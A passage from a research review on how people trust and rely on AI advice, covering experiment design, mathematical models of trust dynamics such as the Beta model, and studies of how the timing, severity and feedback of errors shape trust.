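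Results also depend on whether people or the AI are better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that when people outperformed the AI, combinations tended to do better than people alone, and when the AI outperformed people, combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone. An experimenter can therefore change whether collaboration appears to help by adjusting the AI's accuracy.

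The mix of cases can have a similar effect. In an earlier experiment with the same three fraud analysts, half of the purchases were fraudulent, and explanations appeared to improve accuracy. The benefit disappeared when Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real share of fraud, 15 per cent, let analysts pass doubtful purchases to a senior colleague, and counted the money lost through mistakes. Because they changed several things at once, it is unclear which change mattered most. But accuracy was a poor measure at the real fraud rate, since an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85 per cent of the time and caught no fraud.

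### One-step and two-step workflows

In a one-step workflow, participants see the advice together with the case. In a two-step workflow, they record their own answer first, then see the advice and may change it. Measures such as RAIR require that first answer. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a two-step workflow for at least some participants.

Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's may change the behaviour under study. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its answer from the start. They called the AI useful for 17 per cent of the images, against 36 per cent in the one-step group, though that difference could be due to chance. Other researchers had found less overreliance with a two-step workflow than with a one-step workflow, but the two also differed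 in that the one-step workflow included explanations.

Spillner and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from that of the workflow by testing each workflow with and without explanations. They recruited 298 participants online and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw the same 15 second-year students in random order, with their exam results, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. The records came from real Portuguese students, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes. Participants got no feedback on individual decisions, and at the end they rated their trust in the AI on a five-point questionnaire.

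The average trust ratings were:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two-step | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Neither the workflow nor the explanations had a significant effect on trust by themselves, but the effect of explanations depended significantly on the workflow. Trust was lower with explanations in the one-step groups and higher in the two-step groups. These differences were small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers who used different workflows could therefore disagree about whether explanations build trust, even if they tested identical explanations.

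The results for behaviour were different. Explanations had no significant effect on how often participants accepted the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. The two-step workflow increased overreliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of accepting a given wrong prediction in the one-step workflow would have a 61 per cent chance in the two-step one. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's advice on it. But all 298 participants saw the same four wrong predictions, so the study can't show whether people would respond the same way to other errors.

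Participants in the two-step groups were right 67 per cent of the time before they saw the advice. Final accuracy across all groups was 73 per cent, the same as the AI's alone. The correlation between reported trust and the agreement fraction was only 0.25. Participants who felt they knew the subject well reported more trust in the AI but did not follow its advice more.

### Participants, pay and feedback

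Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, most of them recruited online. Novices are plentiful and inexpensive to recruit, but they may not know enough to find fault with an explanation, and their mistakes have no consequences. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

Professionals make an experiment more realistic, but they are hard to recruit. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, too few to divide into groups, so all three worked first without AI, then with the AI's score and finally with explanations. The effects of practice or fatigue could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. The researchers suspected that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on.

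Experimenters often pay for accuracy to make up for the missing consequences. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 experiments with crowd workers and found that 52 mentioned a bonus, while only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, worked out why it might. A participant who wants to earn as much as possible for the least effort should accept the AI's answer whenever:

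chance that the AI is right ≥ chance of being right alone − cost of effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

The reward is for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working out the answer takes effort worth 1 penny to the participant. The last term is then 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 percentage points. A participant with a 75 per cent chance of being right should therefore accept the answer of an AI that has a 60 per cent chance. An experimenter would record this as overreliance, even though the participant understood the AI perfectly. Buçinca and colleagues and Spillner and colleagues both paid a flat fee, which gives participants nothing extra for accuracy, so only goodwill or interest can justify the effort. Participants paid this way may not read an explanation that would help a motivated user.

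Holstein and colleagues tested the effect of pay on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept the AI's answer or work out their own. Participants who earned 6 pence for any correct answer accepted the AI's answer 51 per cent of the time. When a correct answer earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if participants had worked it out themselves, acceptance fell to 13 per cent. This fall overstates how independent some participants became, because they often chose to work alone and then entered the AI's answer. Several admitted doing this for the bonus.

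Experimenters also choose whether to give participants feedback. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) withheld both feedback on individual trials and the AI's accuracy, so that changing trust would not obscure the effect of the displays it compared. If participants learn of an early error, it could affect every later answer. But participants who get no feedback can't learn which sorts of explanation tend to accompany errors, so an explanation that becomes useful with practice may look useless.

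### Deception and debriefing

Experimenters who simulate an AI usually have to mislead participants, because people might treat the answers differently if they knew a researcher had written them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants thought they were hearing an autonomous AI give its opinion on moral questions, but a hidden assistant was playing recordings in a robotic voice. The researchers told all the participants about the simulation afterwards.

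Debriefing corrects the false belief, but participants still agreed to something other than what took place. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the deception achieves and what harm it could do. Misleading someone about the fat in a plate of churros does little harm. A persuasive false explanation about medicine is riskier, because a participant may go home believing it, so the debriefing should identify and correct the false claims. Spillner and colleagues gave their participants a final score, but participants can't tell from a score which answers were wrong.

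Some experimenters also mislead people about pay. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment that promised a bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone. Crowd workers take part in many experiments, and those who learn to doubt the instructions may respond less to later promises of a bonus. Using a real model avoids lying to participants about what the AI is, which is a reason to prefer one when its errors suit the experiment.

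### Repeated answers from one person

Most participants answer many questions, and their answers resemble one another. A trusting person accepts more of the AI's answers throughout, and a careless one makes more mistakes throughout. The twenty-fourth answer from the same person therefore adds less information than an answer from somebody new. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information:

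effective sample = number of answers ÷ [1 + (answers per person − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. Every answer counts in full if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, each person counts only once, however many questions they answer.

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, 84 people each answered 24 questions with advice, giving 2,016 answers. The statistics they report for the effect of explanations on accuracy imply that they treated all of these answers as independent. If ρ, the correlation between answers from the same person, were only 0.05, the divisor would be 1 + 23 × 0.05 = 2.15 and the effective sample would be 938 answers. At 0.1, it would be 611. Accuracy rose from 68 to 74 per cent with a p-value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in fifty. With ρ at 0.05, the p-value would be about 0.12,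 above the usual threshold of 0.05. Buçinca and colleagues did obtain the same main results when they repeated the experiment. Their comparison of examples with ingredient lists doesn't have this problem, because they analysed it by person, using the 65 people who saw both.

The same check, which treats people as the unit of analysis, casts doubt on one result of the experiment on pay. Holstein and colleagues report that a bonus limited to cases where the AI was unsure raised accuracy from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent, with a t statistic of 5.04, where about 2 is enough for significance. The difference is 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that gives a t statistic of about 0.5, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The fall in acceptance under the 3-pence bonus was 1.59 standard deviations, which is still highly significant under this check.

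One remedy is to average each person's answers before comparing groups. Another is to fit a mixed model, which estimates a separate baseline for each participant and each question, as Spillner and colleagues did for their acceptance data. Neither method can make up for having too few people. Amarasinghe and colleagues collected 500 decisions in every condition, but from only three analysts, so their results are much stronger evidence about those three than about fraud analysts in general.

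## Mathematical models of how trust changes with each success and failure

Researchers study trust dynamics, or how trust changes from one interaction to the next, mainly by analyzing the sequence of each person's answers about trust. Most models of trust dynamics come from research on industrial controllers, drones and robots. They typically use a system's record of successes and failures to predict how much a person will trust it.

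### Lee and Moray's model

John Lee and Neville Moray published an early and influential model of how trust changes in 1992. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the experiment behind it in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They rated their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked, then fell sharply after trials 26 and 40, when a pump did not respond accurately.

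In simplified form, the model is:

trust now = a × previous trust + b × plant output − c × fault

Here "fault" is 1 if a pump failed on that trial and 0 if not, and the researchers estimate a, b and c from the ratings. Because some trust carries over from trial to trial, a fault still lowers trust after the pump has recovered. If a were 0.8, a fault that lowered trust by 2 points would leave it 1.6 points lower than otherwise on the next trial and about 1.3 points lower on the one after. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported that the effects of faults were spread over several trials.

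Lee also used a time-series model to predict when operators would leave the plant on automatic. The model combined operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual skill and their individual biases, and it accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. Self-confidence matters because an operator who distrusts a pump may still leave it on automatic if they think they would do worse by hand.

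### Three regularities

Yang and colleagues list three regularities from this and later work. Trust at any moment depends heavily on trust the moment before (continuity). Failures change trust more than successes do (negativity bias). An average person's trust settles with repeated use of the same system (stabilisation).

Early evidence for negativity bias came from experiments with very few failures, such as the two pump faults. Yang and colleagues therefore gave 75 people a 40-question memory test and an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants saw more failures than in the earlier experiments, and failures still changed trust more than successes did.

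A user can react more strongly to a failure than to a success without overreacting, because the failure may be more surprising. Suppose a user thinks a system is right 80 per cent of the time and gives every outcome equal weight. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, a failure should lower this user's estimate by four times as much as a success raises it. To find out whether people give failures extra weight, researchers need a model that separates the weight of an outcome from how surprising it is.

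### The Beta model

Guo and Yang proposed such a model, with trust running from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The model keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Their starting values, α₀ and β₀, stand for the user's earlier experience of automation. The totals then change as follows:

after a success, α increases by w_s

after a failure, β increases by w_f

expected trust = α ÷ (α + β)

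The two totals define a Beta distribution, which is a curve over the range from 0 to 1. Its mean is the expected trust. The curve narrows as the totals grow, so the prediction becomes more certain. If both weights are 1, this is the textbook Bayesian method for estimating a success rate. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses that method as a benchmark for how people should learn about an AI's accuracy. It also finds that people carry beliefs about an AI over from one kind of task to another, so the starting totals for a new task may partly reflect experience with an earlier one.

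Guo and Yang illustrate the model with a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50. Suppose a user starts with α = 100 and β = 50, which gives trust of 0.67. One success would raise trust to 0.71, and one failure would lower it to 0.50. After 40 successes and 10 failures, α is 900, β is 550 and trust is 0.62. Another success now adds only 0.005, and another failure takes away only 0.02. The general formula shows why:

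change in trust = [w ÷ (α + β + w)] × (outcome − trust)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and w is the weight given to that outcome. The part in square brackets shrinks as experience accumulates, so trust stabilises. The part in round brackets is the surprise. With weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, failures have more effect than successes unless trust is already low (below about 0.29 once the totals are large), because there is then little trust left to lose. Lee and Moray's model has no shrinking term, so a fault reduces trust as much on trial 400 as on trial 4.

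The model also predicts where trust will settle. If the system's reliability is r, it will succeed about r·n times in n tasks and fail about (1 − r)·n times. Expected trust is then:

(α₀ + r·n·w_s) ÷ [α₀ + r·n·w_s + β₀ + (1 − r)·n·w_f]

Dividing the top and bottom by n turns the starting totals into α₀/n and β₀/n, which approach zero as n grows. What remains is:

settled trust = r·w_s ÷ [r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f]

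If successes have a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 50, trust settles at 0.78 when the system's reliability is 0.9, at 0.62 when it is 0.8, and at 0.48 when it is 0.7. If the weights were equal, trust would settle at exactly the system's reliability. A user who gives failures more weight therefore ends up trusting the system too little, however long they use it and however accurately they see its record.

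This conclusion treats a trust rating of 0.62 as if it meant "right 62 per cent of the time". But the participants whose ratings Guo and Yang analysed answered separate questions about trust and the system's reliability, and someone could rate their trust at 0.62 while knowing that the system was right 80 per cent of the time.

### Testing the model

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automatic detector helped them and was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang first estimated the weights and starting totals from the other 38 people's data, then adjusted them to fit the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

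Guo and Yang's model had a root mean square error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for OPTIMo. Root mean square error measures the typical size of a prediction error, with extra weight on large errors. OPTIMo was at a disadvantage because it normally infers trust from a robot's performance and the user's behaviour, and Guo and Yang removed the behavioural data so that all the models would use the same performance record. They did not test the simplest forecast, which is to repeat the person's last known rating. That forecast might be hard to beat, because each trust rating tends to be close to the one before.

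The model fitted some people much better than others. Guo and Yang grouped participants by their average trust and by how closely their ratings matched the model's predictions, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" swung widely in their trust, and "disbelievers" reported very little trust throughout. The name "Bayesian decision makers" is a little misleading, because it describes people whose ratings the model predicts well, whether or not they have learned the system's true reliability.

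Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people who used a less reliable detector (62 to 70 per cent): 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. Disbelievers followed the detector without checking in 18 per cent of trials, against 42 per cent for Bayesian decision makers. Disbelievers also checked the images more often, did worse on the steering task that competed for their attention, and scored lower overall. Chung and Yang predicted a person's type from seven personal characteristics, such as neuroticism, with 70 per cent accuracy. Labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would also have been right 70 per cent of the time, but would not have identified any disbelievers.

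Their estimates of the weights cast doubt on how general negativity bias is. Across all 130 people, the average weight was 2.57 for a failure and 1.64 for a success, but the disbelievers account for that gap, with averages of 6.48 for a failure and 0.43 for a success. Among the Bayesian decision makers, failures had slightly less weight than successes (1.88 against 2.21). With those weights and a detector that is 66 per cent reliable, their trust would settle at about 0.70, a little above the detector's reliability.

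Trust may also take a long time to settle. The Bayesian decision makers' starting totals averaged about 360 combined, and 100 trials would have added only about 210, so their initial attitude still outweighed everything they had seen the detector do.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that either failures or successes can have the larger effect on trust, depending on whether the AI is overconfident or underconfident. They fitted a related model, in which trust also changes in proportion to surprise, to data from 200 people who used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right. When the AI was overconfident, failures affected baseline trust more, with a learning rate of 0.46 compared with 0.29 for successes. When it was underconfident, successes affected it more, with a rate of 0.51 compared with 0.14 for failures. People seem to give more weight to whichever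 outcome is more informative about the system, so a single pair of weights is unlikely to describe someone's reactions to every AI.

The Beta model also predicts at least a small change in trust after every outcome, but people often report none. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After learning whether the AI was right, participants reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of trials, they gave exactly the same answer as before. Reported beliefs moved about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark across all trials, and almost as far as the benchmark when only trials with some movement were counted. The second figure is higher partly because it excludes the trials without movement. Biswas and colleagues also caution that participants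 may not have bothered to report very small changes. Still, a smooth curve may describe the average of many users better than it describes any individual user.

The model also gives all failures the same weight, whatever their consequences. Yang and colleagues imagine a clinical system that wrongly tells two patients they don't need a colonoscopy. One insists on having it anyway, and doctors remove the growths in time, while the other develops cancer. The system made the same mistake twice, but the second patient would probably lose more trust. Likewise, participants in their memory experiment lost more trust after the aid failed if their own final answer was also wrong.

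### What happens when users miss errors

Guo and Yang assume that the user finds out immediately whether the system succeeded. In practice, users often have to judge an answer partly by its explanation, and a persuasive explanation may keep them from noticing an error. The following extension of the Beta model, which is this report's own illustration and not a published result, shows what could happen in that case.

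Suppose the user notices a share q of the system's errors and counts the rest as successes. The rate of failures the user sees, f, is then q × (1 − r), and the settled level becomes:

settled trust = (1 − f)·w_s ÷ [(1 − f)·w_s + f·w_f]

The table applies this formula to a system with a reliability of 0.8.

| Share of errors noticed | Failures seen per 100 answers | Settled trust, weights 20 and 50 | Settled trust, equal weights |
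|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Half | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| A quarter | 5 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

With weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, a user who notices a quarter of the errors made by a system with reliability of 0.8 will have trust of 0.88. Users overtrust this system if they notice fewer than about 45 per cent of its errors. A user who notices half of them has trust of 0.78, which is almost perfectly calibrated, but only because the extra weight on failures offsets the missed errors. With equal weights, any missed error leads to overtrust.

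An unconvincing explanation can instead lower trust by making a right answer look wrong. If the user noticed every error but also mistook one right answer in ten for an error, settled trust under the unequal weights would fall from 0.62 to 0.51. The illustration also leaves out errors that users discover later, such as when a patient returns to the doctor still ill. It is consistent with one finding of *When AI Persuades* (2026), in which trust fell as people repeatedly detected misleading explanations and recovered over runs of harmless ones.

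### Inferring trust from behaviour

People at work can't stop to rate their trust after every decision, so some researchers infer it from what users do. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) assumed that a user's trust is either high or low at any moment, and estimated the chance of switching between the two. Their data came from 196 people who searched simulated buildings for gunmen. A robot that was right 70 per cent of the time advised them whether to wear heavy armour, which slowed them down, or light armour, which left them open to injury.

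In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the robot's advice 97.9 per cent of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.7 per cent of the time. "Trust" in this model is therefore nearly the same as reliance, and the model would assign high trust to a junior doctor on a night shift who relies on software only because there is no alternative. *When To Seek Help* (2024) also uses two hidden levels of trust, but it lets reliance depend on task difficulty too, which separates trust from reliance slightly better.

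Other researchers let a neural network learn the form of the relationship. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI was right. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one interaction to the next, predicted their bets with an average error of 1.8 cents. A simpler method had an error of 2.9 cents when it used only the AI's stated confidence in the current answer, and 2.0 cents when it also used averages of the person's earlier bets and judgements, so most of the improvement came from knowing the user's history. The network predicts slightly better but has no equivalent of w_s and w_f, which makes it harder to learn from it how much a failure reduces trust.

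*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) extends the Beta model. The extended model still estimates trust from the robot's performance, but it scores each step of the robot's movement, so the estimate can change before the task is over.

Of all these models, the one by Akash and colleagues comes closest to including explanations. Their robot gave its verdict alone, the verdict with a sensor reading, or the verdict with a sensor reading and seven thermal images from inside the building. In most situations, the version with images was the most likely to move people from high to low trust. They attribute this to the images, which helped people recognise faulty advice. But the model represents the three versions only as low, medium and high transparency. It has no variable for whether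 an explanation is faithful, how persuasive it is, or whether it supports a right or wrong answer.

Explanations can also change trust in ways that a record of successes and failures can't capture. The Beta model would raise trust after each right answer from the program that sorted messages about Christianity and atheism, even if its explanations had shown the user that it relied on message headers. The model also can't represent discrimination, because it has a single level of trust for the whole system.

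## What errors and feedback do to trust over time

Models of trust dynamics usually treat one failure much like another. Experimenters can test whether an error's timing and seriousness matter by choosing where errors appear in a sequence of answers and observing how people behave afterwards.

### Five confidently wrong answers

In the betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, each participant played 60 rounds. In each round, they saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they had won. ChatGPT wrote the questions with a key fact missing, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. The researchers had tried real trivia questions first, but some participants cheated. The game included no explanations,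 so participants had only the stated confidence to help them judge the answers.

For most of the game, the AI was right about 70 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence was generally higher when it was right (45 to 85 per cent) than when it was wrong (20 to 55 per cent). A control group of 39 people saw only answers of this kind. Another 30 people saw ten of these answers, then five wrong answers with a stated confidence of 70 to 100 per cent, and then 45 more normal answers.

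People who saw the five confidently wrong answers bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent. After round 15 they won about 4.0 cents a round, while the control group won 5.2.

With groups this small, some of the difference could depend on who happened to be in each. The researchers therefore also used interrupted time-series analysis, which compares people's behaviour after an event with their own behaviour before it. In simplified form, the model is:

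bet in round t = b₀ + b₁ × t + b₂ × (1 after round 15, otherwise 0)

b₁ is any gradual trend, such as people betting more as they learn the game, and b₂ is a sudden change beyond that trend. The full model also includes earlier bets and prediction errors. The estimate of b₂ was −1.4 cents. The formula counts the five misleading rounds as "before", so the estimate understates the fall if people began betting less during those rounds.

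Other groups saw one, three, seven or nine confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Sudden change in bets (b₂) | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgements up to round 40 | Correct judgements after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
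| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The drop after a single error could be due to chance. Bets fell most after five errors, and more errors did not lower them further. The percentages of correct judgements are noisy (people who saw three errors ended up judging worse than people who saw five), but after five or more errors these percentages rose again late in the game, while bets hardly changed. In the last 20 rounds, the five-error group judged almost as well as the control group but still bet 1.5 cents less.

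Both of the five-error group's percentages in the table are well above the 78 per cent reported for the group as a whole. The 78 per cent figure probably includes the five misleading rounds, in which participants lost if they believed the stated confidence. If so, the errors did little lasting damage to this group's discrimination and mainly left its members more cautious.

The paper treats the size of a bet as a measure of trust. But participants bet on their own judgement of whether the AI was right, so a small bet can also mean that they were unsure how to read the confidence score. Betting cautiously was reasonable, since participants could not know that the misleading answers were over.

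Misleading confidence can also be costly without damaging trust as much. Another 40 people saw five right answers given with only 10 to 40 per cent confidence. Their bets fell much less than those of the people who saw confidently wrong answers, but they won only 4.2 cents a round afterwards, almost as little as that group.

Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. In a version with both trivia and mathematics questions, the AI gave confidently wrong answers on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other, where the AI had given participants no new reason for doubt.

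### Early errors, late errors and serious errors

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 364 people on how a single error affects trust. Participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children, and watched a simulated classifier label 14 images. Most saw it flag one harmless image as dangerous, while the rest saw no errors. The error came first, last or at a random point, and was either severe or mild according to ratings from an earlier group. All participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

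Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Averaged over both levels of severity, timing made little difference, with trust at 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one.

In the study by Freel and colleagues, a severe late error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error in a military setting, which was statistically significant, and by 0.55 points in a social media setting, which was not. They conclude that people are less forgiving of severe late errors in military work than on social media, but the results support this only weakly. The setting had no significant effect in the overall analysis, and with about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the true drops could easily be the same size. Comparing severe early errors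 with severe late ones in the same setting would test the effect of timing most directly, but the paper does not list this comparison among its significant differences.

Other researchers have found that early errors harm trust more than later ones. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) had 111 people review 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. About half of the participants had studied or worked in entomology. A simulated classifier labelled 19 of the photographs correctly and 21 incorrectly, and participants saw either all the correct labels first or all the incorrect ones first. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

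The order affected the experts' trust but not the novices'. Experts who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which rose only slightly when the classifier became perfect. Afterwards, 8 of these 27 experts said their trust had increased. One noticed the improvement but considered the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

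Part of this result is what an attentive user would report, because the average of the eight ratings includes those that experts gave while the classifier was getting everything right or everything wrong. On a questionnaire at the end, when everybody had seen the same 40 labels, the effect of order was only borderline significant (p = 0.055). But order still affected experts' estimates of the classifier's accuracy, which suggests that first impressions persisted to some extent. The Beta model can't produce such an effect, because in it the same successes and failures lead to the same final trust in any order.

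Novices trusted the classifier throughout and greatly overestimated its accuracy. They received no feedback, so they could learn of an error only by spotting it themselves. Each photograph came with a heat map on which an entomologist had marked the parts of the animal she would use to identify it. The researchers advised participants to consult the heat map when they did not recognise the animal. When the classifier was wrong, a novice who did so would have seen sensible highlights beside the wrong label. This may have kept novices' trust high, but the experiment can't show whether it did because there was no group without explanations.

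In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) measured trust and reliance before and after an algorithm made an error. In their study, 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases, each time before and after receiving algorithmic advice. Reported trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it also recovered. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) also found that early errors do more harm, but its two experiments showed less recovery. An early error caused a large and persistent fall in reliance, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. When users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions, timing no longer made a significant difference.

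| Study | Errors | When people reported trust or made decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freel and colleagues | One in 14 images | Once, after the last image | Lowest trust after a severe error at the end |
| Nourani and colleagues | 21 in 40 images, all first or all last | After every five images | Experts trusted less when errors came first |
| Kahr and colleagues | Early or late in 14 cases | Through the sequence | Reliance fell only after early errors, and recovered |
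| *When Algorithms Err* | One substantial error, early or late | After the error | Early errors had the more lasting effect |

Much of the conflict probably comes from when the researchers measured trust. Freel and colleagues asked about it immediately after the late error, when the error was fresh in participants' minds and they had seen no correct classifications since. Participants who saw an early error had seen 13 correct classifications since then. Kahr and colleagues could observe what happened once the advice was good again. A late error may therefore reduce trust more than an early one at first, but less after a few more cases.

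The studies also differ in other ways. Nourani and colleagues' classifier was wrong more often than it was right, so their experts may have been reacting to a long run of failures rather than to the bad start itself. Freel and colleagues found a large effect only for severe errors, and a disputed jail term may seem less serious than a mistaken military threat. Freel and colleagues also warn that designers could exploit the timing effect by arranging a system's outputs so that a session ends well. A trust questionnaire given at that point would produce a flattering result.

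### Violated expectations

An error changes a user's trust only if the user has some idea of the right answer. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors reduce trust by violating users' expectations. In an online experiment, 218 people assessed six job applicants from their CVs and a system's suitability scores. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. Half the participants also received explanations of the scores.

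Participants trusted the system less when its scores were wrong, and their own assessments departed further from those scores. They also rated how far each output violated their expectations. After controlling for these ratings, a score's accuracy had no further effect on trust and a smaller effect on behaviour. This fits the idea that people distrust a wrong score because it clashes with what they read in the CV.

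The explanations had little effect when the scores were accurate. When the scores were too low, participants who had explanations stayed closer to those scores, so the explanations did not make the clash more noticeable. If the explanations had simply made participants readier to accept advice, participants should also have moved closer to the accurate scores, unless they were already about as close as they could get. It seems more likely that the explanations gave people a reason to accept scores they would otherwise have questioned.

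The evidence on explanations is stronger than the evidence on expectations, because the researchers assigned explanations at random but only measured expectations. Some people may report more violated expectations because they already distrust the system. Hunsicker and colleagues also changed their theory while writing the paper. Their preregistered theory was that the system's perceived competence linked accuracy to trust.

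*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* describes an experiment in which people tried to detect deepfakes with an AI's help. The researchers fitted a computational model to participants' decisions and found that their willingness to agree with the AI changed during the task, depending on how capable they expected it to be. The advice improved detection equally whether participants saw it immediately or after making a first judgement. If trust depends on what users expect, the same error could reduce trust more in a system with a high reputation than in one from which people expected little.

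### Explanations compared with outcome feedback

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to get users to trust a good system, explaining its answers and showing users how the answers turned out. In two experiments, 1,511 people read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each was to want a second date. They then saw a prediction from a real model, which was right about 79 per cent of the time on new cases, and could revise their estimate.

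Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model, either in general or for the particular couple. In half of the conditions within each group, participants also received outcome feedback: after each decision, they learned what the couple had actually wanted.

Outcome feedback increased weight of advice, a measure of how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. Explanations increased it by 0.09 to 0.15. Only one of the four estimates for explanations was statistically significant, and it did not hold up when the researchers calculated it differently. Feedback and explanations did not strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

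The extra reliance did little to improve participants' accuracy. Feedback reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, though the second effect could be due to chance. Explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy in either experiment. These results are surprising because the AI was better at the task than most participants, so moving closer to its predictions should have helped them.

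Ahn and colleagues found that feedback made people's reactions to advice more extreme. If someone first estimates 40 per cent, the AI predicts 60 and the person settles on 70, they have overshot the advice by moving 1.5 times the distance to it, which gives a weight of 1.5. Overshooting rose from 8 per cent of decisions without feedback to 21 per cent with it. Moving away from the advice, which gives a negative weight, rose from 3 to 7 per cent. The researchers attribute the disappointing accuracy to both. Overshooting may have contributed less than they suggest, since the average benefit of advice began to shrink only when the weight reached about 2. Participants may also have overshot because every true outcome was a yes or a no, which makes an estimate of 60 per cent seem too cautious in hindsight.

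When feedback showed people that following the AI had made their estimate worse, they gave its next prediction less weight and tended to make a larger error. This did not happen without feedback, because participants couldn't know that the advice had hurt their estimate. The AI was still the better predictor on average, so one misleading answer was a poor reason to discount the next. Users need to see many outcomes to learn how reliable a system is, and a doctor may wait months for each one.

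An earlier experiment by Kahr and colleagues also found that a system's accuracy affects trust more reliably than its explanations do. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases with help from a model whose accuracy was high or low and whose explanations were human-like or not. They trusted the accurate model more, and their reported trust in it grew as they went through the cases. Human-like explanations had no general effect, but they raised trust in the accurate model.

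This result is more encouraging than the one in the job-applicant experiment, because the gap in trust between the better model and the worse one widened. Participants in the legal task could apparently tell that one model was worse, and a human-like explanation did not make up for that. But the result doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone reject the accurate model's occasional mistakes.

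### Repairing trust

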